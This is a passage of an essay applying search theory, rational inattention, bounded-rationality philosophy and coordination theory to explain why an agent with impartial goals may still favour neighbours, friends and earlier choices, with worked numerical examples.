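where c is the cost of opening the box and x is the reward inside. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward beats z, counting it as zero when it falls short. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price first, and to stop once the best reward found is higher than the reservation price of every box still closed.

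Suppose people would gain 20 on average from the agent's help, with a standard deviation of 10 and a normal distribution, and that it costs 1 to find out how much a particular person would gain. The candidates all look alike at first, so they all have the same reservation price, about 29. The agent asks about people in any order and helps the first who would gain at least that much. About 18% of people would, so it makes between 5 and 6 inquiries on average.

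The agent should stop inquiring at the same point whether it lives in a town of a thousand people or a country of fifty million. Among a million people, the one who would gain most would gain about 69, but the agent would have to make a million inquiries to be sure of finding her. If it helps the first person it finds who would gain at least 29, that person gains about 34 on average. Subtracting the cost of the inquiries leaves 29, compared with 20 for helping someone at random.

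The agent looks further if it will help the same person repeatedly, because one inquiry then pays off many times. Suppose it makes all its inquiries before the first occasion, and that people's needs stay the same:

| Occasions on which the agent will help | Lowest gain per occasion that ends the search | Average number of inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 13 |
| 10 | 39.4 | 38 |
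| 100 | 47.2 | 305 |

When the agent has ten occasions to help, it considers about seven times as many people as it would for one, but then helps the same person every time. Its conduct is about as partial as it can be, even though its value function counts everyone equally and, if it drew the order of its inquiries by lot, everyone had the same chance of becoming the favourite.

### Why the favourite stays the favourite

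In the ten-occasion case, the person the agent chooses gains about 43 each time on average. The agent could ask about somebody new before each later occasion, but there would be fewer occasions left to benefit from finding someone better. The threshold therefore falls, reaching about 36.6 when five occasions remain. The chosen person passed a higher threshold at the start, so the agent has no reason to look again unless something changes.

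Her need could change. If she starts to recover and would gain only 36 each time, she falls below the threshold and the agent should reconsider. But it should start with the people it looked into before, because it has already done the work of learning about them. If one of them would gain 37, the agent helps him without asking about anyone else. There are certainly people it has never considered who would gain more than 37, but finding one would not be worth the effort. So the search also gives an advantage to people the agent once turned down.

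New evidence about strangers can also reopen the search. Suppose there is a flood in the next town, and the agent now expects people there to gain 30 on average instead of 20. With five occasions left, their reservation price rises from 36.6 to 46.6, which is above the favourite's 43, so the agent should start asking about them. Reducing the cost of inquiry also raises the reservation price. If a new register of people in need cut the cost of each inquiry from 1 to 0.1, the reservation price for a single occasion would rise from 29 to 39.4, the same as for ten occasions at the old cost.

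An agent that never checks for such changes will keep its favourite for too long. But checking also takes time and effort, so even a careful agent will sometimes miss a change worth acting on.

### Whom to ask about first

So far, everyone has been equally easy to ask about. Now suppose the agent has ten neighbours, and asking about each one costs 0.5, while asking about a stranger costs 1.5. Both groups would gain 20 on average, with the same spread. The reservation price is then about 32.6 for a neighbour and 26.7 for a stranger, so the agent asks about the neighbours first and moves on to strangers only if none of the ten would gain at least 26.7. This happens about 6% of the time. The other 94% of the time, the agent helps a neighbour without asking about any strangers, though there may be millions of them and they need help just as much.

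This effect is much stronger than the effect of tailoring. A small difference in the effort of asking is enough to exclude almost everyone, because the agent usually finds someone good enough before it gets to them.

However, Weitzman's rule also gives the agent a reason to look into people it knows *less* about. In his main example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies, though it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes longer, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Although alpha looks better by every ordinary standard, including average return, the firm does slightly better on average by developing omega first (56.3 against 55.9), because if omega succeeds, it saves so much that the firm has no need to develop alpha. The order of search depends on how good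 an option might turn out to be, so uncertainty about an option counts in its favour.

Suppose the agent expects a friend and a stranger to gain 20 each, but its evidence already explains 81% of the variance in what friends gain and only 9% for strangers, so it has little left to learn about the friend. If asking about either person reduces the total gain by 1, the reservation value is about 21.8 for the friend and 28.4 for the stranger, and the agent should ask about the stranger first. Familiarity helps people only if asking about them reduces the gain by less, or if the agent already knows that they would gain a lot.

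In Weitzman's model, the agent can't take a reward without opening the box. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops this requirement, which makes the model more realistic here, since people often help without asking. If learning what a candidate would gain costs more than about 4, the agent in our example should ask about nobody and help someone at random. A very high cost of inquiry can therefore produce less favouritism than a low one, if the agent starts out knowing nothing about anyone.

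Weitzman also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. This is often false of people. Asking about one family in a refugee camp tells the agent much about the rest of the camp. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should prefer boxes that reveal something about others, though he saw no simple rule for doing so. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning processes. So an agent that knows nothing about a large group may have good reason to ask about one or two of its members, even if it expects to end up helping someone nearer.

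### Paying attention

Sometimes the information is already in front of the agent, which only has to make the effort to take it in. Economists who study *rational inattention*, a field that grew out of Christopher Sims's work, treat attention as a scarce resource. In their models, an agent decides how closely to look before it decides what to do, and it looks closely only when that is likely enough to change its decision.

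*Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to employers and landlords, who must accept or reject an applicant of unknown quality. Rejection is worth 0 and acceptance is worth the applicant's quality. The decision-maker first sees the applicant's group and starts from the average quality it expects of that group. It can then read the application, which gives a noisy signal of the applicant's quality. Its estimate shrinks towards the group average, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, but here the decision-maker controls the noise. The less attention it gives the application, the more its estimate depends on the group and the less on the person.

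Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and that reading an application reveals its quality completely but takes effort worth 1 unit of quality. In a very selective market, the expected quality might be −5 for group A and −15 for group B. Without reading, the employer would reject everyone. Reading an application from group A is worth about 2.0, because 31% of these applicants are worth accepting. For group B it is worth only about 0.3, because 7% are. The employer therefore reads every application from group A and rejects every application from group B unread, including those from good applicants.

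In a market where most people get in, the expected qualities might be 15 for group A and 5 for group B. A landlord who read no applications would accept everyone. Only group B's applications are worth reading, since 31% of them would reveal a bad tenant, so the landlord accepts everyone from group A unread. Across the two markets, group B gets less attention when being read could get an applicant accepted, and more when it could get them rejected. Yet in both markets the decision-maker places the same value on equally good applicants from either group.

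Bartoš and colleagues tested this by emailing replies to job and apartment advertisements in the Czech Republic. They randomly gave each applicant a name that sounded Asian, Roma or like those of the Czech majority. The emails linked to a personal website or a CV, so the researchers could see who opened it and how much they looked at. Landlords invited 78% of applicants with majority names to a viewing, but only 41% of those with minority names. Employers invited 13% of applicants with majority names to an interview, 8% of those with Roma names and 5% of those with Asian names.

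As the model predicts, landlords were *more* likely to open a minority applicant's website, and more likely to look up the applicant's occupation once there, while employers were least likely to open the CV of an applicant with an Asian name. A later version of *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern among employers in a second country, and finds that unemployment also made employers less likely to read on.

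The reversal between the two markets is hard to explain by a general reluctance to think about minorities, which would reduce attention in both, or by minority applicants' papers being less informative. But the reversal doesn't show that the landlords and employers were free of prejudice. For example, a landlord who dislikes Roma tenants might open the website to look for an excuse to refuse. *Roma and Bureaucrats* (Mikula and Montag), a later experiment at Czech job centres, found substantial evidence of ethnic animus as well as discrimination by social status.

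In the model, an agent with no preference for either of two groups can still treat them very differently, even if it could learn about both equally easily, because the effort of learning magnifies any differences in its initial expectations. If the agent expected the same of both groups, with the same uncertainty, it would learn about both or neither.

In the model, the earlier the decision-maker learns which group an applicant belongs to, the more its attention to the remaining information differs between groups. An impartial agent that doubts its own expectations could therefore reduce this inequality by reading about a person's needs before learning where that person lives or how they are related to the agent.

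### How past choices shape later beliefs

An employer that never reads applications from group B will never discover that it was wrong about those applicants. *Rationality in context* (Klein, Marx and Scheller, 2020) simulates a population in which agents' choices distort what they learn. These agents bargain for themselves rather than help others, but their evidence has a similar problem.

One hundred simulated agents meet in random pairs to divide a surplus worth 4 per round. Each demands either 3 or 1. If both demand 3, neither gets anything and they try again in the next round. Once one of them gives in and demands 1, they split the surplus 3 to 1 until they separate, after 10 to 20 rounds. If both give in at once, each gets 2. An agent chooses only its "toughness", the number of rounds it will hold out.

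The agents learn about other people's toughness from experience. An agent that outlasts its opponent sees exactly when the opponent gave in, but an agent that gives in first learns only that the opponent was tougher. After each encounter, an agent gives 90% of the weight to its old beliefs and 10% to the new observation.

Klein and colleagues compared several strategies, with twenty agents using each. Maximisers chose whatever toughness had the highest expected payoff given their current beliefs. Experimenters did the same in 90% of encounters, but in the other 10% they never gave in. The experimenters earned more than the maximisers in every setting tested. Maximisers often gave in early, so they got little precise information about tough opponents and underestimated the payoff from holding out.

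Part of the experimenters' advantage came from the information they gained by holding out. To separate this from any profit in holding out itself, Klein and colleagues added agents that behaved like experimenters but learned nothing from the encounters in which they held out. The real experimenters did significantly better than these agents.

Klein and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is not enough for rationality. I. J. Good's proposal to weigh the benefits of deliberation against its drawbacks offers a reply, since the maximisers in the simulation consider only the payoff of their current encounter. An agent that maximised its expected total over *all* its encounters would count what it could learn from holding out, and might well behave like an experimenter.

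The same goes for an agent that helps people. Suppose it can help either a neighbour, who would gain 24 each time, or strangers from a group it knows little about. It has a credence of 0.8 that these strangers gain 20 on average and 0.2 that they gain 30, so it expects 22. If it considers only the present occasion, it will help the neighbour every time. But suppose helping one stranger would reveal which average is correct. The expected gain on that occasion is 2 lower than from helping the neighbour. With probability 0.2, though, the agent would learn that it can achieve 6 more on every later occasion by helping strangers, which is worth 12 in expectation over ten occasions. The agent should therefore help a stranger first if there are at least two later occasions, even though it expects that stranger to gain less than the neighbour would.

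A far-sighted impartial agent will sometimes help strangers in order to learn, so it will have done some testing of whatever favouritism it ends up with. An agent that looks only at the next decision can keep the same favourites for much longer, only because it happened to meet them first.

### Deciding how long to think

Working out a reservation price also takes thought, so the regress that Good's standard faced arises here too. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), Thorstad describes it as a series of levels: choosing an act, choosing a way of deliberating about acts, choosing how to choose that way of deliberating, and so on. If each level adds options that the agent ought to consider, it is unclear which problem the agent should solve.

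Some theorists have looked for a solution at the limit of this infinite series. Others have tried to prove that, beyond some level, further deliberation would always lead to the same act. Thorstad thinks that neither approach describes a real bounded agent, who could hardly represent such a series. Another answer, which he attributes to Jon Elster, is to stop at some level and settle for an act that is good enough. Thorstad replies that stopping does not guarantee a good enough act, and that deciding what counts as good enough can itself take deliberation.

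Thorstad's own answer is to assess each level separately. An act is rational if it has the highest expected utility of the available acts, and a way of deliberating is rational if it has the highest expected utility of the available ways of deliberating. Costs of thinking count at the second level but not the first. The agent faces a problem at a level only if it really has options there, and people probably have options at only the first few levels. They also don't need to calculate at the higher levels. Thorstad suggests that people regulate their thinking largely by responding to feelings that arise as they think.

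By contrast, Thorstad finds in Herbert Simon and most of his followers the view that behaviour is rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation. The difference matters for partial procedures. In Thorstad's example, someone booking a hotel room for a conference takes the first one that costs under $150, is within five miles, has three stars and includes breakfast. This is often a sensible way to choose, but it will reject an excellent $100 room six miles away, and may then lead her to book a barely adequate one for much more.

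A charity worker who considers only people living within five miles follows a similar procedure. Unlike Weitzman's threshold, which anyone who stood to gain enough could pass, the five-mile limit excludes people who live further away, however great their need. As Thorstad argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, such shortcuts work well in some environments and badly in others. The limit might be sensible if need is spread evenly and travel takes most of the worker's day, but foolish if most of the people in need live further away.

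Suppose the limit is a good rule overall, but she has read a letter about a man six miles away who would gain 60, when nobody nearby would gain more than 35. She ignores the letter because of the rule. On the view that Thorstad attributes to Simon, ignoring it is rational if following the rule was. On Thorstad's view, it was rational to adopt the rule, but it is irrational not to help the man. Thorstad's verdict seems better for an impartial agent, because it leaves her with something to correct when she notices the mistake, instead of treating every result of a good rule as justified.

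His view helps her less while she is deciding which letters to open. She can't know which letters would show that her rule has failed until she reads them, and the rule exists to save her from reading them all. We can judge what she did by assessing the levels separately, but she still has to decide how much to read, and no exact answer is available.

### Thinking harder about friends

The cost of thinking may also explain partiality in what we believe. If someone tells you that a close friend has been stealing from work, you will probably want to hear more before you believe it. Many philosophers think friendship requires something like this, but the requirement is hard to accept if it means believing something the evidence doesn't support.

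In *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad argues that the requirement friendship places on us concerns inquiry, not belief. A good friend might spend longer looking for an innocent explanation and ask more people what happened, then believe whatever the evidence supports. Thorstad is a consequentialist about inquiry, so he judges these efforts by their results. This leads him to a more moderate view of what friends owe each other than some of his rivals hold.

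An impartial agent could have good reasons to inquire in this way. A mistaken belief about a friend may hurt the friend badly, and it will affect many later decisions, just as a poor choice of recipient does more damage when the agent will help ten times. These reasons pass the swap test, since everyone else has the same reasons to think carefully about their own friends. But they support more effort only while it could still improve the agent's beliefs. If the friend has confessed and the agent has checked the records, an impartial agent has no reason to keep looking for a way to clear him.

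Thorstad also thinks that a theory of inquiry should be sensitive to what is at stake, and he uses this to explain what is wrong with many stereotypes. He might defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both take a shortcut, but the second would risk much more harm if it were wrong. The same point applies to the employers in the Czech experiment. In the model, an employer weighs the effort of reading a CV only against its own possible gain. An impartial employer would also count what the applicant stands to lose if nobody reads it, so it would read more CVs, perhaps including some from the group it expects less of.

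### Plans that grow from where they started

An agent's limits also affect how it combines its decisions. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that agents should choose plans, and should choose acts because they are part of those plans. He adds that a realistic agent can't aim to find the best plan, because there are far too many plans and a plan for one evening can't be compared directly with a plan for a whole year.

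Pollock proposes *locally global* planning, in which the agent has one overall plan that covers everything it currently intends to do. The agent considers small changes to this plan and accepts each one that improves the plan as a whole.

This makes early commitments hard to replace. Suppose the agent already drives its neighbour to the hospital every Thursday, which is worth 24. It then discovers that helping a stranger on Thursdays instead would be worth 27. But the neighbour has arranged her treatment around the lifts, and rearranging it would lose 5. Switching would be worse by 2 overall, so the agent keeps driving the neighbour. Every other commitment it builds around the lifts will make them harder to replace.

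An agent that considers only small changes to its plan may never find a very different plan that might be much better, such as organising the whole week around people across town, because each small step towards it makes things worse. Whom the agent favoured would then depend on whom it happened to help first, even if it judged every change impartially. It could reduce this risk by occasionally considering a much larger change, but this would take more deliberation.

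### Breadth against depth

An agent may also have to choose between thinking about many people and thinking carefully about a few. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality* (2026), a workshop paper, propose that moral problems differ in two ways. The *breadth* of a problem depends on how many parties the agent represents separately, and its *depth* on how far the agent follows the consequences of its acts. More exactly, they represent a situation as a network. Breadth b is the number of parties plus the number of direct influences between them, and depth H is the number of steps ahead that the agent looks. Their simple model of the cost is

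αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where B is the agent's budget, α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of working out what will happen in it.

With a budget of 100 and α, β and p all equal to 1, an agent considering ten people who don't affect one another has a breadth of 10 and can look nine steps ahead. With fifty such people, it can look only one step ahead. If the people affect one another, the budget runs out much sooner. Four people who all influence one another have six connections between them, so their breadth is also 10. Nine such people have a breadth of 45, and the agent can again look only one step ahead. By this measure, thinking about a close family of nine is nearly as demanding as thinking about fifty unconnected strangers.

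Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both limits with a small online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause lasting resentment. Sanctioning all three scores better over two steps (−0.09 against −0.30, where higher is better) but worse over an infinite future (−0.96 against −0.63). A moderator who looks only two steps ahead therefore makes the wrong choice. So does one who looks much further but groups the extremists and the connector together, because that moderator has to treat all three alike.

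An agent can group people together without leaving anyone out. In the basic model, everyone belongs to some group in the agent's representation, so an agent could consider each of its relatives separately, treat a whole foreign country as one unit, and still count everyone's welfare in full. The people abroad would be at a disadvantage only because the agent couldn't tailor its help to differences between them.

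Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that the major ethical theories are efficient strategies for different parts of this space. Utilitarians use most of their budget on breadth, which suits large populations whose members have little effect on one another. Care ethicists, who emphasise particular relationships, represent only the network around them, in moderate depth, which suits small groups whose members depend heavily on each other. If they are right, an agent with an impartial objective could do best by reasoning like a care ethicist at home and like a utilitarian when it gives to charity.

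This account is suggestive, but the evidence for it is thin. The trade-off between breadth and depth follows almost immediately from the cost formula, which Kanwal and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to work with. They describe their versions of the ethical theories as "deliberately schematic". A care ethicist would also deny that relationships matter only because thinking about them is an efficient use of limited deliberation.

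### Does any of this change the agent's goals?

Most of the partiality in these arguments is partial conduct. Weitzman's searcher gives all its help to one person, but would have given it to anyone else who would have gained as much and came up at the same point in the search. The five-mile limit and the restriction to nearby relationships, however, are partial procedures, because they exclude people before the agent compares how much they would gain.

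None of the arguments gives the agent a partial *final goal*, partly because of how theorists set up the problem. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) explains that theorists using this approach start from some conception of things going well, then ask how an agent with limited resources can best bring this about. Kanwal and colleagues likewise hold their moral objective fixed and score every strategy by how far it falls short. Such an argument can justify ignoring most of the world's population for most of the day, but it can't show that their welfare matters less.

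It may be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether its procedure or its final goal is partial. One test is to lower the cost of thinking. When the cost of an inquiry falls from 1 to 0.1, Weitzman's searcher goes from considering 5 or 6 people to about 38. An agent that cared only about its own family might instead use the extra inquiries to learn even more about them.

The care ethics strategy of Kanwal and colleagues is a harder case. An agent using it evaluates acts only by their effects on nearby relationships, so what it maximises at the time is not impartial. With more deliberation, it could look further ahead for the same few people and never consider anyone else. Whether the agent still has an impartial final goal depends on whether something in it, besides this evaluation, would lead it to switch strategies when another one would do more good.

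## What should an impartial agent do when it cannot tell what others will do?

So far, the agent has chosen as if nobody else were helping. But its offer to drive a neighbour to the hospital is worth nothing if her sister is already driving her. If the sister and the agent each assume that the other will do it, the neighbour misses her appointment. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* argues that an individual can get no useful guidance from the principle of utility without some knowledge of how others are likely to act. An agent with credences about other people's acts usually has some guidance, but it may still not know what they will do, even if they share its impartial goal.

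### Two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other. The total value of the result, counting everyone's good, is:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the total is 6. Each has done the best he could, given what the other did, because pushing alone would have produced 0. But the total is 4 less than if both had pushed. Regan credits Allan Gibbard with an essentially identical example, published in 1965.

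Whiff and Poof want exactly the same thing, unlike the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma, who each have their own interests and do better for themselves by betraying the other. Larry Temkin has argued that there can be an "Each-We Dilemma", in which we produce a worse outcome together if each of us does the most good he can individually. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, reply that his argument is more controversial than it may first appear, including on impartiality. In Regan's case, at least, nothing forces the bad outcome on the pair, since when both push, each is also doing the best he can given the other's act. The same holds for the best joint outcome in any such case, because if one agent could improve on it by changing his own act, it wouldn't be the best.

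Regan judges acts by their actual consequences, but an agent that maximises expected value needs a credence p that the other agent will push. Pushing then has an expected value of 10p and not pushing 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push if p is above 3/8. If both agents have credences below that, neither will push, and they will get 6 instead of 10, however much they care about everyone.

Regan shows that agents with no information about each other can do badly if they treat each other's choices as equally likely. In this example both would push, but only by luck. Suppose we change one number, so that the total is 5 if Whiff pushes alone. With even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. The total is 5, which is less than if both had pushed or neither had.

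The agents also cannot always rely on being alike. In another of Regan's examples, the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Two agents who reason identically will do the same thing, so the most they can get for certain is 3. If each instead pushes with a probability of 80%, they average 3.2, and no other probability does better. To get 4 every time, they need some difference between them that settles which one pushes.

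Regan's own solution, co-operative utilitarianism, has two steps. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof is going to leave his button alone regardless, Whiff should make the best of it and leave his alone too. The first step is the hard one for an agent with limited information. Regan says he is mainly concerned with theory, and he spends relatively little of the book on how to identify co-operators in practice.

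### The Altruist's Dilemma

*Doing our 'best'?* (Hayward 2024) describes a larger case of this kind. Henry leaves university wanting to make the world better, and asks an organisation of effective altruists how. They agree with him that certain political reforms would do enormous good, but think it unlikely that enough people will work for them. They advise him to earn a lot of money and give it to effective charities instead. Henry then realises that many of his equally committed friends have received the same advice, and that together they could probably have won the reforms. The organisation predicted that too few people would join, and its advice helped to make that prediction true.

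According to Hayward, treating the others' choices as equally likely makes things worse here, because each graduate will conclude that too few will campaign. Whether this is true depends on the numbers and on what "equally likely" means. Suppose there are 100 graduates. The reform is worth 1,000 units of good and will succeed if at least 70 campaign, while each graduate who gives to charity instead does 5 units of good. If they all give, the total is 500. If 70 campaign and 30 give, it is 1,150.

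Henry's campaigning makes a difference only if exactly 69 of the other 99 campaign. If he imagines each of them tossing a fair coin, the chance of this is about 1 in 31,000, so campaigning is worth about 0.03 and he should give. He could instead treat every number of other campaigners from 0 to 99 as equally likely, as Regan does in a similar example. The chance is then 1 in 100, so campaigning is worth 10 and he should campaign. If all 100 graduates reason this way, they win the reform. Both methods represent complete ignorance, but they lead to opposite choices. Even with coin tosses, Henry should campaign if the reform needs only 60 people, because his chance of being decisive rises to 1.3%.

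Regan shows that Henry would be mistaken to count his share of the credit for what the group achieves, rather than the difference he makes. Suppose 60 participants are enough to produce a benefit of 110, 99 people are already taking part, and Jones could do 1 unit of good elsewhere. His share of the credit for joining would be 1.1, so he joins, though he adds nothing to the benefit. Now suppose the benefit is only 50 and exactly 59 others are taking part. His share would be about 0.83, so he stays away and the whole 50 is lost.

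Hayward argues that the organisation couldn't solve the graduates' problem by telling them all to campaign, because fully rational graduates will follow advice only if they can see that it is right. A public recommendation can settle which of two equally good options people choose, such as which side of a path to walk on. But he thinks each graduate has a stronger reason to give to charity than to campaign, so a recommendation wouldn't change their choice.

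This seems to underrate advice. Charity has the higher expected value only because of what each graduate expects the others to do, and a public recommendation to all 100 could change that, though it might not. Regan points out that if Whiff and Poof agree to push and then both ignore the agreement, each has still done the best he could given the other's act. Experience may even count against the agreement, because if both left their buttons alone last time, each has some evidence that the other will do so again. An agreement works between people who already have some confidence that others keep their word, and a shared goal doesn't guarantee this confidence. Most people have it, though, and Whiff and Poof need only enough to raise each one's credence that the other will push above 3/8.

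A conditional pledge would be more reliable. Suppose the graduates can sign a promise to campaign that takes effect only if at least 70 people sign, and then binds only the first 70. If too few sign, Henry gives to charity as before. If his signature brings the number up to 70, it adds 1,000 in value and removes 70 donations worth 350 in total, for a net gain of 650. If more than enough sign, his signature affects who campaigns but not how many. So if signing has a downside of 0.1, he should sign if he thinks the chance that his signature will bring the number up to 70 is more than 1 in 6,500.

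The dilemma therefore disappears if people can easily make a pledge and enforce it. It remains if nobody knows how many campaigners are needed, or if people can't safely make promises or can easily break them. Regan discusses an example from Gerald Barnes in which 500 of a dictator's 1,000 subjects could overthrow him by rising up together, but his secret police catch anyone who tries to organise them. If nobody acts, each subject has done the best thing given what the others did.

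Hayward's own remedies resemble a pledge. He wants people to become "default cooperators", who do their part in the best joint plan without calculating each time whether enough others will, and he thinks solidarity and law can help. Once most people behave this way, an agent that does calculate will usually decide to cooperate too. But cooperating by default is wasteful when too few others cooperate. If only 40 graduates campaign and the rest give to charity, the campaigners achieve nothing and forgo donations worth 200.

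### Ten helpers and ten people in need

The difficulty so far has been getting enough people to do the same thing. When people need separate help, an agent must also avoid doing what somebody else is already doing.

Suppose there are ten helpers and ten people in need. Each helper can help one person, each person would gain 20 from being helped, and a second helper adds nothing. The helpers can't communicate. They care equally about all ten people, so each helper might think it fairest to pick someone at random.

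Each helper has a 9/10 chance of not picking a particular person, so the chance that none of the ten does is (9/10)¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, then, about 3.5 people get no help, while others get two or three helpers. With n helpers and n people, the expected proportion who get no help is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows.

Now suppose that each helper lives next door to a different one of the ten. If they all help their nearest neighbour, nobody goes without, and the total gain rises from about 130 to 200. No helper knows more about their neighbour's needs than about anyone else's. They should favour their neighbours only because this prevents two helpers from helping the same person. Avoiding such duplication was also part of the advantage of sectors in Jackson's crowd-control case.

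Helpers could also use alphabetical order instead of nearness to decide whom to help. If each had complete alphabetical lists of the helpers and the people who need help, the first helper could go to the first person, the second to the second, and so on. This would coordinate them equally well, though some helpers might have to cross town. But each helper would need both lists, whereas to help a neighbour they need only know who lives next door.

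The ten helpers don't need a precedent to establish such a convention, although *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* argues that a society of ideal act-utilitarians could not create the precedents on which coordination often depends. If the other nine pick at random, every person has the same 39% chance of having no other helper, so even a slight saving in travel is a reason to go next door. That reason becomes stronger once the others also lean towards going next door. Suppose each of them goes next door 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all ten people. The chance that nobody else is helping is then 43% for the agent's own neighbour and 38% for anyone else. Unlike Whiff and Poof, the helpers can reach the best outcome in small steps.

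Helping the nearest person works perfectly here only because the example is so neat. The table shows how many of the ten people go without help, on average, when we change it:

| Situation | Each helper picks at random | Each helper takes the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Each helper lives next door to a different person | 3.5 | 0 |
| The same, but each helper has a 20% chance of being absent | 4.3 | 2 |
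| The same, but one helper can help five people, five can help one each, and four can help nobody | 3.0 | 4 |
| All ten helpers live near four of the people, and six live far away | 3.5 | at least 6 |

In the last two cases, the helpers would do better to choose at random than to help those nearest to them. Some of them would duplicate each other's help, but everyone would have a chance of receiving it. Both rules are still poor, because a shared plan could help all ten people in each case.

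### One goal, different information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a general theory of such problems in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). By a team they mean a group whose members share one goal but have different information and control different acts. Each member i observes something, yᵢ, and follows a rule αᵢ that assigns an act to each possible observation. The problem is to find the set of rules that maximises

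E[u(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), s)]

where s is the true state of the world and u is the value that everyone wants to maximise. Each rule can depend only on what that member observes, but the team should choose all the rules together.

For example, two nurses work in separate villages, and a depot between them has one dose of a drug. Each nurse has a patient whose case is equally likely to be urgent or not. The patient would gain 30 from the drug if the case is urgent and 10 if it isn't, and each nurse can see only her own patient. If one nurse calls the depot, her patient gets the drug. If both call, the courier tries to sort out who should get it and arrives too late to help either patient.

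Two nurses who care equally about both patients should agree that one village always gets the drug. If one nurse always calls and the other never does, the drug does 20 units of good on average. If each nurse instead calls only when her own patient's case is urgent, the average is 15. Half the time exactly one case is urgent, and the drug does 30 units of good. The other half of the time, both nurses call or neither does, and nobody gets the drug.

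When both nurses follow the obvious rule, neither can improve the average by changing her own rule alone. Team theorists call such a set of rules *person-by-person optimal*. The best set of rules always has this property, but a set can have it without being the best, as with the two buttons. Radner showed in 1962 that, roughly speaking, any person-by-person optimal set is also the best when members can adjust their acts gradually and the value of the result is a smooth, concave function of those acts. This result doesn't apply to the nurses, because each can only call or not call.

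The nurses could also avoid permanently favouring one patient by having one nurse call on even dates and the other on odd dates, which keeps the average at 20. If one nurse can tell the other whether her own patient's case is urgent, the average rises to 25, because the other nurse then calls only when the first doesn't need the drug. The message is worth sending if sending it reduces the value by less than 5. If it reduces the value by more than that, they should follow a rule that ignores everything they can see about urgency.

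Citizens, unlike members of a team, often don't share a goal. In a 1982 essay, *Utilitarianism, Information and Rights*, the economist Partha Dasgupta considered a government that wants to promote everyone's welfare but can't find out all that citizens know about their own needs and abilities. He argued that such a government may get better results by leaving some decisions to individuals, which gives a utilitarian a reason to recognise rights to make those decisions.

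In the earlier choice between meals and lifts, an official who knows nothing about individual patients and has to choose for all of them achieves an average benefit of 20. Patients who choose for themselves get about 24, so the right to choose is worth about 4 per person, even if each patient thinks only about himself. If their separate choices would together lose more than 4 per person, perhaps because too many of them want the van at the same time, the official should decide. This argument therefore supports a right to choose only while patients know more about their own needs than the official does.

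### What an assignment needs

Goodin sees special duties, like those of the doctors in his hospital example, as general duties that a society has divided among its members. In his example of a beach full of bystanders, appointing a lifeguard ensures that someone goes in to attempt a rescue and that the rest stay out of the way. He thinks national boundaries work similarly, by giving each state the job of protecting particular people.

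If special duties are only a means of carrying out general duties, the general duties can override them. Special duties would then also need supporting arrangements, which they would not need if they held for their own sake.

One is backup. When each helper has a 20% chance of being absent, an average of two of the ten people get no help, and no other helper knows about it. Suppose the houses stand around a square, and each helper, after helping their own neighbour, checks on the next person along and helps if nobody has come. A person now goes without help only if both their own helper and the helper who would check on them are absent, which has a probability of 4%. The average number without help falls from 2 to 0.4, a gain of 1.6 × 20 = 32. On average eight helpers are there to check, so checking is worthwhile if each check loses less than 4 in value. The helpers must also know who is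 backing up whom, because if they all look out for everyone, they face the same problem as on the beach.

The other is a way of moving resources. In the third row of the table, the helpers have enough for ten people, yet four people get nothing because one helper has five times what he needs for his own neighbour. Suppose that extra help would be worth 4 to his neighbour, and that the same amount would be worth 20 to someone who has had none. He should then send his surplus to the four helpers who have nothing, as long as more than a fifth of it arrives. They can give it to the people next door, so nobody has to work out the needs of strangers. If he knows all this and still gives the surplus to his neighbour, he can't justify it by saying that she was assigned to him.

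### Would an impartial planner choose families and nations?

The obvious objection is that nobody designed the assignments we have. Children get their parents by birth, whatever those parents can afford. War and inheritance have settled most national boundaries, and the states with the most people in need often have the fewest resources to help them. The world looks more like the last two rows of the table than the first. An impartial planner might leave most children with their parents, who are already there and will get to know them well, but would hardly choose the present division of wealth among states.

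Goodin accepts much of this. He thinks it doesn't matter how responsibilities came to be assigned. A hospital could justifiably divide patients among its doctors alphabetically if every patient got good care. If a state has too few resources for the people assigned to it, other states should transfer resources or take over some of the responsibility. A refugee whom no state protects is like a patient assigned to no doctor, and is therefore everyone's responsibility. Goodin's theory gives rich countries a reason to help foreigners.

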